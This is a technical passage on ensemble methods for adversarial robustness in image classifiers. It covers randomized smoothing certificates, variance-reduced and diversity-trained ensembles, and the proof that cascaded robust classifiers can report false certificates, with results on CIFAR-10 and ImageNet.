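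A learned gate therefore does not seem to create robustness, any more than an average does. The 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 support this, since the experts failed even though the router mostly withstood the attacks. The more promising designs adversarially train the experts themselves, as *Divided We Fall* does. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an earlier design that mixes ordinary experts, adversarially trained experts and experts for fog and snow. Its designers trained the gate together with the experts' last layers to avoid obfuscated gradients.

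### Randomized smoothing

Every figure so far in this section is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only images for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation up to a stated size.

For large networks, the main way to get such proofs is randomized smoothing. It is itself a kind of ensemble, in which one network votes on many noisy copies of the input. If $F$ is the network and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, the smoothed classifier answers with the class that $F(x+\epsilon)$ produces most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if the top class has probability $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

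$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof uses no information about the network except $p$. The worst network consistent with a given $p$ has a flat decision boundary. Moving the image a distance $r$ straight toward that boundary lowers the top class's probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r=R$. For any other network consistent with $p$, the top class keeps its majority at least up to distance $R$.

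With $\sigma=0.5$ and a network that classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat", $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At 99%, the radius is 1.16. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. To certify that radius at this noise level, the network would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the copies.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the usual procedure is to classify 100,000 noisy copies and calculate a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, that bound limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ raises the limit, but the network then misclassifies more images because they are noisier.

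### Less variance under noise

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single network in this procedure with an ensemble. The ensemble averages the logits of its $k$ networks on each noisy copy, and the result counts as one vote.

Averaging helps because the noise makes the true class's lead over its rival fluctuate, and the fluctuations differ somewhat between networks. If those of any two networks have correlation $\zeta$, averaging multiplies the variance of the lead by

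$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

while the mean stays the same. Suppose that with one network the lead is normally distributed with a mean of one standard deviation. It is then positive 84% of the time, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is 0.50. With ten networks and $\zeta=0.25$, the standard deviation falls to 57% of its old value. The lead is now positive 96% of the time, and the radius is 0.88.

That is a gain by a factor of 1.75, the same as the linear calculation gave for averaging ordinary members. That calculation was only a rough estimate about the nearest adversarial example, whereas this procedure checks the result on every image. The gain depends on the average lead being positive, because if the networks are wrong on average, the ensemble is wrong more consistently.

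The table compares single networks with ensembles of networks that differ only in their random seeds. Images that the classifier gets wrong or can't certify count as zero in the average radius. The noise level was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for ImageNet.

| Data | Training | Members | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ensemble | Certified at radius 1, one network (%) | Certified at radius 1, ensemble (%) |
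|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 10 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency under noise | 10 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, under noise | 10 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | 3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet | Consistency under noise | 3 | 1.022 | 1.108 | 35.0 | 37.2 |

On CIFAR-10, ensembling added 21% to the average radius after the simplest training but only 7% and 3% after the better methods. Those methods already make a network's predictions steadier under noise, so they leave less variance for averaging to remove. Training a single network with a better method raised the radius more than adding nine networks trained with the simplest method. Each result used 500 test images, so a difference of one percentage point is five images.

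Naively certifying one image with ten networks takes a million network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. If the defender fixes the required radius in advance, a few hundred copies of the image are often enough, so they sample in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 and stop as soon as the answer is clear. They also evaluate the networks in order and skip the rest if the first five agree. These changes made certification 67 times as fast at a radius of 0.25 and about 12 times as fast at 1.5.

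Three ResNet-20s also outperformed one ResNet-110 after the simplest training, with a combined 47% of its parameters. Adding members helped much more than giving a single network enough extra noisy copies of the input to match the ensemble's total number of evaluations. The exception was at radii too large to certify with the smaller number of copies. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* describes a related scheme that weights the members unequally.

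### Diversity and margin

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, trained the members to suit each other. Their starting point is a condition on the members' gradients. Let $\bar m$ be the true class's average lead over a rival, in probability, and $\bar g$ the average of the members' gradients of that lead. If each member is $\beta$-smooth, the ensemble is safe within an ℓ2 distance $r$ provided that, for every rival,

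$$\|\bar g\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\bar m}{r}-\beta r .$$

If it is safe, the same inequality must hold with a plus sign in front of $\beta r$. For linear members $\beta$ is zero, so the two conditions are identical and the largest safe $r$ is $\bar m/\|\bar g\|_2$, the distance to the boundary. Larger leads and more diverse gradients both increase that distance. For two members with perpendicular gradients, the diversity increases it by the same factor of $\sqrt2$ as before.

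Ordinary networks are far from smooth, but averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise makes it smooth, with $\beta=2/\sigma^2$. But the condition still cannot guarantee a radius above $0.71\sigma$, because $\bar m$ is at most 1. Yang and colleagues therefore used the condition only to design a training penalty that favors diverse gradients and large leads on noisy images. They certified the trained ensemble with the usual smoothing procedure.

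On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, a single network had a certified accuracy of 21.9% and a plain ensemble of three had 24.2%. Their training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 30.3%. At a radius of 2.0, it reached 20.3%, compared with 16.0% for the best earlier result. They report that the penalty adds little to training time, but certifying three members still takes three times as many evaluations as certifying one.

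Here, unlike in the white-box tests of GAL, diverse gradients seem to help, and they improve certified accuracy, which no attack can reduce. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from diversity. At the same radius, Horváth and colleagues measured 28.0% for one network with adversarial training under noise, and 30.4% for ten such networks with no diversity penalty. The test images and the number of members differ, but training each member better might produce much of the increase from 21.9% to 30.3%.

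### Certificates can fail when members are combined

A defender can also combine networks that each have their own certificate. A popular method is a cascade, which runs the networks in a fixed order, uses the first one that can certify its answer, and reports that network's certificate as its own. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate may be false even if every network's certificate is valid.

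Suppose that at an image $x$, network A can't certify its answer but network B certifies "cat", so the cascade reports a certified "cat". At another image $x'$, within the certified distance of $x$, A certifies "dog", so the cascade returns "dog" without using B. Neither network has violated its certificate, and B still answers "cat" at $x'$, but the attacker has changed which network's answer the cascade returns.

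Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such switches and ran it on published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% was only 11% accurate under attack. Combining models in a cascade almost always gave less robustness than the best single model's certificate guaranteed.

A vote avoids the problem. If more than half of the members certify "cat" at $x$, those members all predict "cat" everywhere within the certified distance, so the majority can't change. The early stopping that Horváth and colleagues use is also safe, although it resembles a cascade, because they combine the members before smoothing. The proof therefore covers the combined classifier, whatever rule it uses to decide which members to evaluate.
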